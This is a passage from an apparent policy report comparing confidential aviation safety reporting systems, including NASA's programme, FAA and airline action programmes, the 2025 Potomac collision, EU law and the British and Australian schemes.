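With a direct appropriation, Congress would give NASA money specifically for the system. The NTSB, an independent agency, makes its own case for funds, as in its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. This suits a body that sometimes has to criticise the FAA, as the NTSB did after the crash of Flight 514. A separate budget line would also make any cut public. But the system would be a tiny item in NASA's budget, competing with spacecraft that have far more powerful supporters.

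Aviation already has something close to an industry levy. The FAA's programmes are funded mainly by the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025). Taxes on air tickets and aviation fuel supply much of that fund. But the money passes through the FAA, so a levy would make NASA more independent only if the law sent the proceeds directly to the reporting system.

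If the levy were compulsory, an airline could not stop paying after an embarrassing bulletin, as it could with a voluntary subscription. Airlines could still lobby over the rate, and they would have an interest in what NASA published. Aviation organisations got airline names kept out of the early database even though they paid nothing for the system.

An endowment would offer the most freedom from year to year, but it would need a large sum at the start. If trustees spent 4 per cent of the fund each year, they would need $75 million to produce the $3 million that the aviation contract now costs. The income would also not automatically grow with the work. NASA's estimate of yearly aviation reports rose from about 99,000 in its 2022 filing to 126,000 in 2025. With a fixed income, the trustees could face the same shortage that Connell described, and no agency would be responsible for covering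 it.

There is also a reasonable case for the FAA to keep paying. It can act on many of the warnings, and an agency that pays for information has some reason to read it. A custodian with its own endowment might collect excellent reports that nobody in authority felt a need to use. The FAA could make NASA less vulnerable by committing money for several years at a time and publishing the amount as a separate budget line. If it also tied the amount to the number of reports, NASA would not have to examine a smaller share of them whenever that number rose.

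## Disputes over penalties and over acting on warnings

Dividing the work between NASA and the FAA creates two problems. NASA protects reporters' names but does not decide their penalties. The FAA cannot question the people who report hazards to NASA, even though it can remove many of those hazards. The disagreement over penalties became a public dispute in 1979. The gap between learning of a hazard and fixing it has lasted longer, and a collision near Washington in January 2025 can be used to test how much harm it does.

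### The fight over the waiver

On 16 March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced that the agency would end the programme's "blanket immunity", his term for the 1976 penalty waiver, under which one report protected everyone involved in an incident. He proposed to keep reporters' names secret but to punish violations that the FAA discovered by other means. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," Bond said, according to Eisenbraun.

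The FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and Bond said the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also thought the FAA would lose little if the system collapsed. The agency's regional directors had all said that NASA's reports gave them no significant new information, and Bond complained that much of the material was nearly a year old and unverified.

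Bond's enforcement figures looked weaker on inspection. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA missed the 45-day deadline for querying NASA. He found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures in another 40 per cent. NASA's staff examined about 3,300 of the queries the FAA had sent in 1978 and found that only 175 matched a report. Of those, 21 involved deliberate acts or other conduct the waiver did not cover, so the FAA could have pursued them anyway.

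Bond's objection was still reasonable in principle, since a pilot could break a rule in full view of a controller and escape any penalty because somebody else had posted a form. The aviation organisations admitted that some people abused the waiver, but they considered the abuse minor compared with the value of what pilots and controllers were disclosing.

Distrust made the argument harder to settle. John O'Donnell, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, said that no pilot would describe an incident in detail and "then have the FAA build a case against him". O'Donnell had misunderstood Bond's plan, under which the FAA would never have seen the report. But Burton had already warned that ordinary users, who tended to suspect the FAA, might confuse losing the waiver with losing their anonymity. NASA had also recently contradicted the FAA's projections of near collisions in controlled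 airspace, which made agreement harder.

The House subcommittee questioned Bond on 3 April and planned a second hearing. Bond had asked NASA's advisory committee for its views and then disregarded them. On 30 April Bond offered to postpone the change until 1 July and work out the terms with the advisory committee, and Burton cancelled the second hearing.

The compromise narrowed the waiver almost to its present form. The FAA's circular of 15 June 1979 required each person to file separately and excluded from the waiver anyone the FAA had found in violation since the programme began in 1975. The exclusion now covers only the previous five years. The FAA would also no longer drop an investigation when it learned of a report. In return, the promise not to use the reports as evidence became a federal regulation, now 14 CFR 91.25.

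The published terms gave air traffic controllers less certainty. The circular excluded them from its waiver and left their treatment to internal FAA directives. The FAA employs most American controllers, so it was deciding whether to punish its own employees.

### Reynard's case for use immunity

NASA took no official side on the waiver because, Reynard explains, it saw the matter as one between the FAA and the aviation community. NASA did supply facts, including the analysis of the FAA's queries, and one of its senior officials testified about the value of confidentiality. Staying out of the decision was sensible because if NASA had campaigned for the waiver, the FAA could have dismissed it as the pilots' advocate, and supporting Bond might have lost it the pilots' trust.

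Reynard gives little explanation for the view that use immunity is essential while a penalty waiver may not be, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Without use immunity, a pilot who reports a mistake may give the FAA evidence it would not otherwise have, so reporting is riskier than silence. With use immunity but no waiver, the pilot's risk is about the same either way. A waiver makes reporting safer than silence. Someone who wants a hazard fixed may still report without that reward, but few people will report if doing so puts them at greater risk.

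Bond had argued similarly that reporters no longer needed the waiver, because NASA had shown that it could protect their identities. The programme's founders, however, had judged the waiver "an absolutely critical incentive", partly because it let people describe a colleague's mistake without exposing the colleague to punishment.

Reynard's claim is also about starting a system, which is different from withdrawing a promise people already rely on. Pilots who see the FAA cancel one protection may reasonably wonder whether it will keep the others.

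Reynard nevertheless thought that narrowing the waiver had probably saved the reporting programme. Reynard believed the FAA would otherwise have eventually abolished both the broad waiver and the programme. Nobody can test that prediction, but it is believable because Bond seemed indifferent to whether the programme survived.

### Warnings that NASA cannot check

Bond was right that NASA had not verified its reports. NASA's analysts are not allowed to check a report with anyone except the person who filed it, which avoids alerting a control tower, for example, that somebody has complained. Reynard adds that NASA lacks the resources to investigate anyway.

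The FAA receives an allegation from a person it cannot interview. It could ask NASA to put a question to the reporter, but once NASA has returned the identification strip, NASA no longer knows who that is. The FAA has to look for other evidence, such as radar records, charts or similar reports.

NASA warns of urgent hazards in de-identified alerts. In 1979, it issued an alert only if the reports were credible, the danger did not result from negligence, and a technically feasible solution existed. By about 1995, it had sent more than 1,128 alert bulletins and 553 less formal notices. It had also held calls with the FAA's safety office every two weeks for eight years. It now holds monthly calls with the FAA and others.

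The FAA does not have to act on NASA's warnings. In its 1979 circular, the FAA said it would correct problems "as necessary", which left the agency to decide what was necessary. Reynard describes NASA's influence as "moral suasion" and says its data often gave a final push to proposals that already had support.

NASA has sometimes persuaded the FAA to act. Eisenbraun describes a pilot flying towards Las Vegas at night. Controllers cleared the pilot to descend to 3,500 feet, then gave a new heading. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. Another pilot had reported the same problem. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. The FAA also acted after reports that controllers at Tucson were directing aircraft at 3,500 feet towards a 3,699-foot mountain.

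The FAA could check both of those hazards against a map, so it hardly needed the witnesses. A report about confusing instructions or an overloaded controller is harder to confirm without talking to the people involved. Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, doubted that a shortage of reports was the critical problem in safety reporting. Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* quotes a passage he wrote about medicine in 1998, in which he asked "what is a sufficiently strong signal to warrant action?"

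### The warnings before the 2025 collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted helicopter path along the Potomac River. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter flying over the river's east bank at the route's published altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to that runway.

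One controller was handling both the aeroplanes and the helicopters. The helicopter's crew twice said they could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it themselves, and the controller agreed both times. The NTSB concluded that the crew were unaware of the impending collision.

Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls in the area for years. The counts in this table come from the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The shared pool contains safety data from airlines, the FAA and others, which the MITRE Corporation analyses for the pool's members.

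| Source of reports | Who ran it | Who could see it | Relevant reports near the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | NASA | The public | 33 (1988–2024) |
| Airline action programmes | Airlines, with the FAA | Airlines and the shared pool | 85 (February 2020–October 2024) |
| Controllers' voluntary programme | FAA air traffic arm | FAA air traffic arm and the shared pool | 26 (January 2011–August 2023) |
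| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA air traffic arm | FAA air traffic arm and the shared pool | 90 (March 2013–March 2024) |
| Near Midair Collision System | FAA safety office | The public, until 2021 | 30, not all involving helicopters (1987–March 2021) |
| Army near-miss reports | US Army | US Army | None (October 2019–February 2025) |

Some of these reports probably describe the same events, so the numbers can't simply be added. The Board still thought it reasonable to conclude that people had reported more than one close call a month in the four years before the accident.

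NASA published only 33 reports, but some came very close to describing the accident. Controllers wrote about the difficulty of handling helicopters and aeroplanes at the same time. One pilot had changed course about 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter near runway 33. Another said that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the aeroplane and then appeared to turn into its path. In April 2024 a pilot using a different approach reported a helicopter about 300 feet below and asked for better separation. NASA may have received more reports, since it does not publish all of them.

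The best-known figure from the investigation is 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In March 2025, according to FlightGlobal, the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but the final report shows that the count came from radar. It therefore measures how often aircraft were close rather than complaints, and it does not indicate whether the pilots could see each other.

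### Whether custody was to blame

The FAA's air traffic arm could see NASA's reports, both kinds of controllers' reports and the radar data, and had limited access to the airlines' reports. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the Board had concluded that the air traffic arm had multiple opportunities to identify the danger but failed to recognise or reduce it. FAA officials admitted at the investigative hearing that they had missed the signs.

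Part of the explanation is how the FAA reviewed its data. An automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the FAA's air traffic arm classified none of them as a near midair collision. Its reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and in the region including Washington they did not normally look for voluntary reports about the same events.

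The pattern was also less obvious before the crash than it looks now. The 85 airline reports were among 16,116 connected with the airport. Cockpit collision systems ordered evasive manoeuvres less often there than the national average, which could have reassured an analyst. But those systems do not issue such orders to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, so the measure did not cover the altitude at which the aircraft collided.

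The strongest evidence against blaming NASA's custody of the reports is that the FAA had also heard from its own controllers, whom its managers knew and could question freely. After a near collision in 2013, a working group at the airport's tower proposed moving or eliminating the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. In later years it made further proposals to move the route. Members recalled that the FAA gave little explanation for not adopting these proposals. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused, partly because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement".

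The Board found that limited access to data and limited use of it had hindered efforts to identify the danger. But NASA's published reports were open to everyone. The restrictions applied mainly to the airlines' and controllers' confidential reports and to some data on aircraft positions. The Board addressed none of its 50 recommendations to NASA.

Confidentiality may have done real harm in one way. Many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had triggered collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. A de-identified report is a poor way to tell an operator that its helicopter was involved. The FAA could have used radar to notify operators without exposing a reporter, and the Board recommended that the FAA set up a process for notifying the parties promptly. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight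 5342*, told the Board that the FAA requires operators to share information about hazards with outside parties but does not ask the same of its own air traffic arm.

The investigation also found some evidence for keeping reports outside the FAA. One air traffic specialist would not speak to investigators until after retiring, and a former employee at the tower said managers discouraged reports because they reflected badly on the facility. Other controllers, however, said they were comfortable using the FAA's voluntary programme.

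Before the collision, therefore, the FAA failed to use warnings it already had. The collision is weaker evidence of how the FAA responds to NASA's alerts, because the Board did not say in its review of the 33 reports whether any of them led to an alert. NASA may also have missed the pattern.

### Orders or public answers

One possible remedy is to let the custodian order the FAA to fix a hazard, but the custodian would then begin to resemble a regulator. Before ordering the FAA to close Route 4, NASA would have had to establish that the danger was real, which would mean questioning pilots, controllers and helicopter operators, whom it does not now investigate. It would also have had to weigh the danger against the needs of police and medical helicopters. Anyone who opposed the order might challenge it in court and demand the reports it was based on.

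This objection has limits, because pilots would have little reason to fear a body that could order the FAA to redraw a chart but could not fine them. Controllers would have more reason to worry, since an order about their tower could lead managers to look for whoever had complained. The greater danger is that NASA would need to verify reports and defend its decisions, and both would make it harder to keep reports confidential.

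A duty to answer in public would be less intrusive. The NTSB already works in a similar way. It cannot compel the FAA to accept a recommendation, but it publishes the FAA's response and its own assessment of that response. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged the FAA to restrict helicopters on Route 4 when aircraft were using the runway involved in the collision. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts, and the NTSB recorded that the FAA had done more than it was asked. However, the FAA had other reasons to move quickly, because the collision had killed 67 people and drawn national attention.

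A regulator's public answer can also be a refusal. The NTSB had pressed the FAA to require charter and commuter operators to install ADS-B equipment that displays the broadcast positions of nearby aircraft. In November 2024 the FAA replied that it would "not pursue additional ADS-B operator requirements at this time". After the collision, an FAA official said that the agency supported requiring the equipment much more widely. The earlier exchange did not change the FAA's policy, but it left a dated record of the agency's refusal.

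The same approach could work for NASA's alerts. The FAA would have a fixed period to say what it had checked and what it would do, or why it would do nothing. The work looks manageable, since NASA averaged roughly 60 alert bulletins a year up to 1995. Replying would not be new, because recipients answered most of the bulletins NASA sent in the reporting program's first quarter. NASA would have to omit details that might identify a reporter at a small airport. The FAA might give stock replies, but outsiders could at least see and challenge them.

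A duty to respond publicly only to NASA's alerts would not have covered the clearest warnings at Reagan National, which came from the tower's controllers. If the duty had also covered the controllers' written proposals, the FAA would have had to explain publicly, before the collision, why it was not moving Route 4.

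## Reports held by regulators and by companies

Unlike NASA, an airline that collects its own employees' reports can question the crew, look up the flight and rewrite a checklist, and a regulator can change a national procedure. But both can punish the people who report, so each has to convince them that admitting a mistake will not hurt them.

### Inside an airline action programme

American Airlines started the first airline action programme in 1994. By the end of 2008, more than 70 operators had nearly 170 such programmes, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). Pilots, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew at the same airline often have separate programmes.

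Each programme's agreement follows a template in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). An employee sends a report to the programme's manager, who usually works for the airline and keeps the database. The manager passes it to an event review committee, which has one member from the airline's management, one from the union and one FAA inspector.

The FAA's *Lessons Learned and Best Practices for ERC Members* (2025) explains that the committee can know the reporter's identity, which is confidential outside the committee. The manager may remove the name from the copy that members read before a meeting, so that they don't prejudge someone they know. The date, the place and the aircraft's tail number stay in, because the inspector has to check whether the FAA already has evidence about the event. The inspector may brief FAA colleagues about the event, but may not identify the reporter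 to them.

An FAA employee can therefore learn the reporter's name, which the FAA's agreement with NASA prevents for reports sent to NASA. Reporters rely instead on rules about what the FAA and the airline may do with the information.

| Committee's decision | What the FAA may do | What the airline may do |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the report | Take no action against the reporter | Require training, but not use the report for discipline |
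| Rejects it as reckless, intentional or outside the programme's scope | Use the basic facts of the event to start its own investigation | Discipline the employee only on independent evidence |
| Rejects it because of suspected crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood | Use the whole report as evidence | Use the report for discipline |

The FAA can learn of a violation from a rejected report. But the regulation on NASA's reports forbids the FAA to use those reports or any information derived from them.

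The three members try to reach a decision they can all accept. If they can't agree about a report of an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it. Since 2018, federal law has presumed that a report qualifies until the committee or the FAA's member finds otherwise.

Reporting can also expose a colleague. If a pilot's account implicates another employee covered by the programme, the committee may invite that person to file too, and an invited colleague who doesn't file in time faces referral to the FAA. NASA's promise of confidentiality, by contrast, covers everyone involved in an event, whether or not they have filed.

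### What the employer gains and what can go wrong

The committee can interview the reporter and investigate the event, whereas NASA can only telephone the reporter. The committee can also arrange retraining and check whether the problem recurs. NASA acknowledges that company programmes gather details about a particular organisation that people might not report in large numbers to a national system, and that they allow solutions designed for that organisation.

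The airline still decides whether to fix its own faults. It may adopt, change or decline the committee's recommendation about a systemic problem, but if it declines, the programme's manager must record why. The union and the FAA can see the reasons, but the public normally can't.

NASA also warns that fear of legal liability can distort a company's internal investigation, and that a company may want to suppress information that makes it look bad. But liability can also give a company a reason to collect safety data. According to Duke (2001), in *A Long-Standing, Successful Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the head of safety at British Airways argued that an airline would be liable if it had tools for collecting safety data and didn't use them.

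British Airways limited its managers' power by not letting them see pilots' names in its flight-recorder data. The airline's analysts saw only a code for each pilot, and only the pilots' union could match the codes to names. If something in the data needed explaining, a union representative telephoned the pilot. The arrangement did not cover written reports, which pilots sent to the company, but it shows that an employer can study its pilots' mistakes without knowing who made them.

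An FAA inspector on the committee is supposed to provide outside scrutiny, but that scrutiny can be weak. In January 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked for protection under their airline's programme, and the committee granted it.

The committee's airline and union members received the report immediately, but its FAA inspector, who had once flown for the same airline, received it a week after the accident. A second FAA inspector then complained to a confidential hotline. The committee's inspector gave that complaint to the airline and the union, according to *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General.

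The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents, as NASA's system does, because government investigators would examine them anyway. The FAA disagreed, arguing that employees might be more candid with a committee they trusted than with investigators. Its 2020 list of grounds for rejecting a report still does not include accidents.

The auditors also found that the airlines kept the data on their own computers. Confidentiality rules prevented the auditors from examining it, and the FAA had no national collection. One airline received 310 reports in a quarter, but the FAA's summary listed three safety improvements and did not describe the rest of the reports. Other summaries listed the same problems, such as missed checklist items, quarter after quarter. United's warning about the approach to Dulles had stayed inside the company in much the same way.

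The FAA hired MITRE to build a shared pool of airline data, and 13 major airlines had joined by 2009. But an executive board had to approve each query, and the results were not public.

### Why four pilots' programmes lapsed

Delta's programme for pilots ended in December 2006, and those at American, Comair and US Airways ended in late 2008. The airlines and unions all said they supported the idea, but they disagreed about what an airline could do to a pilot who had filed a report.

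At Delta, the union objected when the airline ordered extra check rides, or flying tests, for pilots who had reported mistakes. Delta's managers told the auditors that the union wanted them left alone. Many pilots regarded a check ride or extra simulator session as punishment, even if the airline called it something else.

American Airlines and its pilots' union could not agree on how far the airline could discipline a pilot for an event it had learned of from a source other than the pilot's own report. The union accused the company of using the reporting programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, NBC DFW reported.

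These disputes were more dangerous because each agreement expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it. Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, told AeroSafety World that the problems would probably not have arisen without that rule. Rory Kay, the safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, defended renewal because the programmes depended on trust, which had to be rebuilt as people changed jobs.

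Delta and its pilots announced a revised programme on 28 January 2009, after the FAA urged them to settle. It resembled the one at Northwest, which had merged with Delta the previous October. American and its union restored their programme in March, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009), though the auditors still described the work as unfinished in May. By then US Airways also had a new agreement with its pilots.

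Comair's difficulties spread to its mechanics, who withdrew from their own programme in 2010, alleging that the airline and the FAA had punished members for filing reports (AIN, *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program*, 2010).

The FAA has since removed the expiry date, so programmes now continue indefinitely, with a review every two years. Any party can leave at any time and for any reason, but reports already in progress keep their protection. A union can therefore threaten to leave if the airline treats reporters badly, but leaving closes the programme to the people the union represents. Pilots could still file with NASA while their airlines' programmes were closed, but the FAA's penalty waiver did not stop employers from disciplining them.

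### Most of NASA's reports now come through airlines

In its 2025 filing, NASA expected airlines to forward copies of 107,100 aviation reports a year, 85 per cent of the total. The airlines use their own forms and send NASA selected parts of each report electronically. NASA expected the other 18,900 or so to come directly from the people who wrote them, 240 of them on paper.

NASA argued in the same filing that people are assured of confidentiality because they report directly to NASA rather than to an employer or regulator. But only 15 per cent of the expected reports are made this way. The people who file the rest tell their employer first, and if they do so through an airline action programme, an FAA inspector may also learn their names.

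The figures weaken but don't refute the claim that people report mainly because NASA is separate. An airline pilot may use the company's programme because it can fix a local problem or because its form is at hand. Some pilots presumably also want a copy at NASA because it may support a claim to the FAA's penalty waiver if the committee rejects the report. The totals do not distinguish between these motives.

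The direct reports are better evidence that people value a separate recipient. There are more than three times as many each year as NASA received in the late 1970s, even though many airline employees now have another option. But some of the people who file them have little choice. NASA notes that many reporters have no other voluntary and confidential system, and private pilots, for example, have no airline to report to.

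For reports that airlines forward to NASA, the agency's independence matters more after someone has reported than before. Its analysts can compare reports from rival airlines and publish their findings without an interest in protecting any airline's reputation. But NASA's database is incomplete, because some reports from the airlines' programmes never reach it.

### The FAA's programme for its own controllers

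In July 2008 the FAA began a programme for air traffic controllers, modelled on the airlines' programmes. The agency both employs and regulates the controllers, but through different offices. The Air Traffic Organization employs them, and the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service regulates that organisation.

A controller files a report online. Analysts, who may be contractors or FAA employees, remove identifying details and attach any other information about the event. A committee with members from air traffic management, the controllers' union and the oversight service then decides whether to accept the report. If it does, the FAA cannot discipline the controller for the event. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Reporting Programs* (2021), each committee member must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

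Controllers used the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) heavily. It had received more than 41,000 reports by the end of 2011, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight, Accountability* (2012). People will evidently report to a regulator under some conditions, even though the FAA's 1975 programme failed. But the controllers' union had helped to write ATSAP's rules and sat on its committee, and analysts removed the names first. Those protections make ATSAP a poor test of how controllers would respond to the FAA's promise alone.

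Unlike NASA, the committee can also demand that the responsible part of the FAA fix a problem. Reports about a shortened runway at Chicago led the FAA to issue a national order on how controllers should communicate such changes. Other reports helped resolve a long-standing problem with altitude readings in cold weather.

About half of the reports of specific events described something that was not in the FAA's official incident records. The committees did not check those accounts with the controllers' workplaces, because doing so would have told managers that somebody had made a mistake, and members believed that controllers would then stop reporting. The FAA had therefore accepted much the same limit on checking reports as NASA, even though it had full access to its own staff and records.

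Local managers also struggled to use the results. Management, the union and the oversight service all had to consent before data could be released. One manager asked about errors at their own facility and received an account with the times and working positions removed, which made it useless for serious analysis.

The auditors suspected that the committees were too lenient. In fiscal 2011 the committees assigned training in 108 of about 8,500 event reports, or 1.3 per cent. In one case, a controller had been certified for a position for only eight days when a small aeroplane and a Boeing 737 came much too close together. The facility's managers asked for more training, but the committee refused because the controller had no "performance history". NATCA, the controllers' union, replied to the audit in *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety*, arguing that much of the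 information might never have come to light without the programme.

A promise not to punish brings in more information, but a committee worried about losing that information may hesitate to correct a weakness, even when a controller's managers want to address it.

### Europe puts the protection in law

The European Union relies more on legislation. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other workers to report listed types of event within 72 hours. They normally report to their employer, which has another 72 hours to notify the national authority if the event qualifies. Employers and governments must also provide systems for voluntary reports of other events and hazards.

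Each EU member state may designate its civil aviation authority, its accident investigation authority, another independent body based in the EU, or a combination of these to receive reports at national level. A government can therefore give the job to its regulator or set up a system closer to NASA's. Either way, the recipient must handle reports independently and protect the identities of reporters and anyone mentioned in the reports.

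Employers must also appoint people to handle reports independently. Those people may disclose names to other staff only when an investigation absolutely requires it. Governments may not record personal details in national databases. The employer investigates risks in its own operation and sends its findings to the authority when it identifies an actual or potential safety risk. The authority monitors the response and can require further action.

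The regulation also bars governments from bringing proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent violation that they know about only because of a report, although national criminal law can override this. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct, or cases where someone clearly and seriously disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional responsibility.

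An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to a body designated by the member state. A European airline's duties continue even if an agreement lapses. In the disputes at Delta and American, by contrast, the parties had to negotiate the limits on discipline themselves, and the programme closed when they failed to agree.

But the legal protection has gaps. Prosecutors may still want the reports, and the regulation leaves governments to arrange in advance how their aviation and judicial authorities will balance justice against the supply of safety information. Employees can also only complain about retaliation they recognise, so a refused promotion is harder to challenge than a dismissal letter that cites a report.

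Governments must tell the European Commission every five years how these protections are working. The number of reports is a poor measure of trust because many are compulsory. A better measure would be whether people report mistakes that nobody else could have noticed, since a legal duty to report those is hard to enforce.

### The FAA's order of October 2026

On 28 October 2026 the FAA published an order protecting information that companies and other outside participants volunteer through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. The team includes groups for airlines, private flying, helicopters and drones. The order covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about how members carry out recommended improvements (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

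The FAA generally won't release this material under the Freedom of Information Act, and the protection can last indefinitely. It does not cover suspected crimes, deliberate falsehoods, reckless conduct or substance abuse. The agency may still publish de-identified or combined data to explain a new rule or share a safety lesson.

The order mainly addresses a company's fear that information it gives the FAA will reach journalists, competitors or lawyers. A pilot's fear of the FAA itself is a different problem, and the order does not put an independent body between pilots and the FAA or replace NASA's system. It also does not clearly protect a company's own copy of the information. The FAA already had a similar order for airline action programmes, but the court in the Comair case still found the airline's reports were not privileged.

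### Using law in place of separation

A strong statute could stop an employer from punishing a reporter and keep reports out of court, neither of which NASA's independence can do. It would also be more durable than the agreement between NASA and the FAA. After the Comair ruling, the Flight Safety Foundation called for legislation to protect voluntary reports, and its general counsel compared the protection they needed with the existing law on cockpit voice recordings.

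Law is less effective at controlling how people act on what they already know. An inspector who learns a pilot's name may obey every rule about evidence and still watch that pilot more closely. A manager may order a check ride out of concern for safety, but the pilot may experience it as a penalty. Delta's dispute was about this kind of action, which a statute can't easily forbid without also preventing useful training.

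The controllers' programme offers the best evidence here on whether a promise not to punish is enough. The FAA had agreed not to discipline controllers over accepted reports, yet the committees would not let managers learn of unrecorded errors. Committee members thought that controllers needed secrecy as well as immunity. They may have been too cautious, but they worked with the reports and had reason to understand why controllers kept submitting them.

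A regulator can provide some of that secrecy without a separate agency, as the FAA does by having analysts remove controllers' names. A law could require this separation and punish anyone who breached it. Reporters would still have to trust the regulator to keep their names from the rest of its staff, which an outsider would find hard to check. Controllers, whose union sits on the committee, would probably find this easier to accept than a private pilot with no representative there.

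Legal protection can therefore replace a separate custodian where reporters have enough power to make sure it is honored, but it is a less convincing substitute where they don't. The two methods also work well together. A European government can appoint an independent recipient and still protect reporters from their employers under the regulation. In the United States, Congress could make NASA's reports privileged in court, which would protect people whose names the agency has not yet removed.

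## Other third parties that hold safety reports, and how all the models compare

Few countries have a research agency like NASA that knows aviation well and has no part in regulating it. In Britain a charity holds the reports, and in Australia the accident investigator does. In the United States, a statistics agency holds reports about offshore oil and gas, and a non-profit company analyses pooled data from airlines. None of these bodies can fine people or suspend their licences for what they report. Their difficulties have mostly concerned money, law and getting somebody to act.

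### CHIRP, a British charity

The Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) is for people who feel unable to take a safety concern to their employer or to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator. The Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine set it up in 1982, when accidents with human causes were not declining as fast as others. After an industry review, it became a charitable company in 1996, with independent trustees overseeing its management and money. *Who Cares About CAIR* (Sullivan, 2001), a conference paper by the manager of Australia's confidential scheme, gives this history.

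The CAA pays for CHIRP's whole aviation programme. According to CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), the regulator has no access to the charity's computers and receives only processed information without names. However, the CAA nominates one of the charity's trustees. The current nominee, Glenn Bradley, became the CAA's head of flight operations in October 2020, according to CHIRP, so a senior official of the regulator has a say in the charity's strategy.

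CHIRP's staff know who has reported. They approach a company or the CAA only with the reporter's permission and after removing identifying details. In the year to March 2025, the charity accepted 477 aviation reports and raised 69 with companies or regulators. One concerned ground staff who tried to declare boarding complete while passengers were still queuing between the aircraft door and the galley. The airline changed its boarding policy. Another company took remedial action after CHIRP told it about an aircraft that had flown with unresolved entries in its technical log.

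Many people who report to NASA are describing their own mistakes and want protection from the FAA. CHIRP's reporters more often complain about rosters, fatigue and pressure from managers, so they usually fear their employer. Private pilots who report to CHIRP are an exception, and mostly write about their own errors.

That difference helps to explain what the CAA receives for funding CHIRP. CHIRP's *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024) lists a monthly summary, regular meetings and 17 assessments of particular organisations, which the CAA used in its safety reviews and audits. Each assessment combined reporters' accounts of an organisation with its responses to CHIRP's enquiries. The arrangement hides the reporter's identity but not the company's, whereas NASA's early database left out airlines' names. A flight attendant with a complaint about rosters may need the regulator to inspect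 the airline. CHIRP says its reports prompted CAA inspections that led some companies to change their policies, but that confidentiality prevents it from giving many details.

In 2023–24 CHIRP had the equivalent of 2.2 full-time aviation staff, supported by volunteer experts on four advisory boards. No statute appears to protect its files specifically, so confidentiality depends largely on the charity's own rules and computer security. In 2024–25 a licensing problem at its IT supplier stopped new reporters from using the website. CHIRP treated this as a critical incident and published other ways to report. It found no loss of confidence in its handling of data.

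A slower decline in reports to CHIRP may matter more. The charity accepted an average of 797 aviation reports a year from 2014 to 2019, two-thirds more than in 2024–25. In that last year alone, reports from airline pilots fell from 98 to 52. CHIRP says it does not yet know whether to be "concerned or reassured". Pilots may be using their companies' systems instead, which CHIRP recommends as the first choice. But many of the pilots who wrote to CHIRP described distrust of management, and some were worried about using their company's system. CHIRP also found that it had done too little to make potential reporters aware of its service.

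CHIRP's separate programme for seafarers has more secure funding. Five organisations gave it grants in 2024–25, none of more than about £65,000, so losing one would hurt the programme but probably not close it. It has no official link to the countries that register and regulate ships, but it approached 15 of them about safety concerns that year and says that all but two took action. This suggests that a custodian can persuade regulators that have no agreement with it, though CHIRP is judging its own success.

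### REPCON and Australia's accident investigator

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates accidents, and a separate agency, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), regulates aviation. The ATSB's predecessor opened a confidential reporting scheme in 1988. The ATSB closed the scheme in February 2004 and explained in its publication *The Australian Air Safety Investigator* that compulsory reporting was working very well and that airlines had set up their own confidential schemes.

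Its replacement, the Aviation Self Reporting Scheme, resembles the FAA's penalty waiver. Under the 2004 terms, pilots and other licence holders could report their own inadvertent breaches to the ATSB within 10 days and receive a numbered receipt. If CASA then tried to suspend the licence or collect a fine, the receipt would stop it. Australia put this protection into legislation, whereas the FAA's waiver rests on a circular that the agency can rewrite. The Australian terms were stricter in that a pilot had to file before CASA issued a notice and could claim protection only once in five years.

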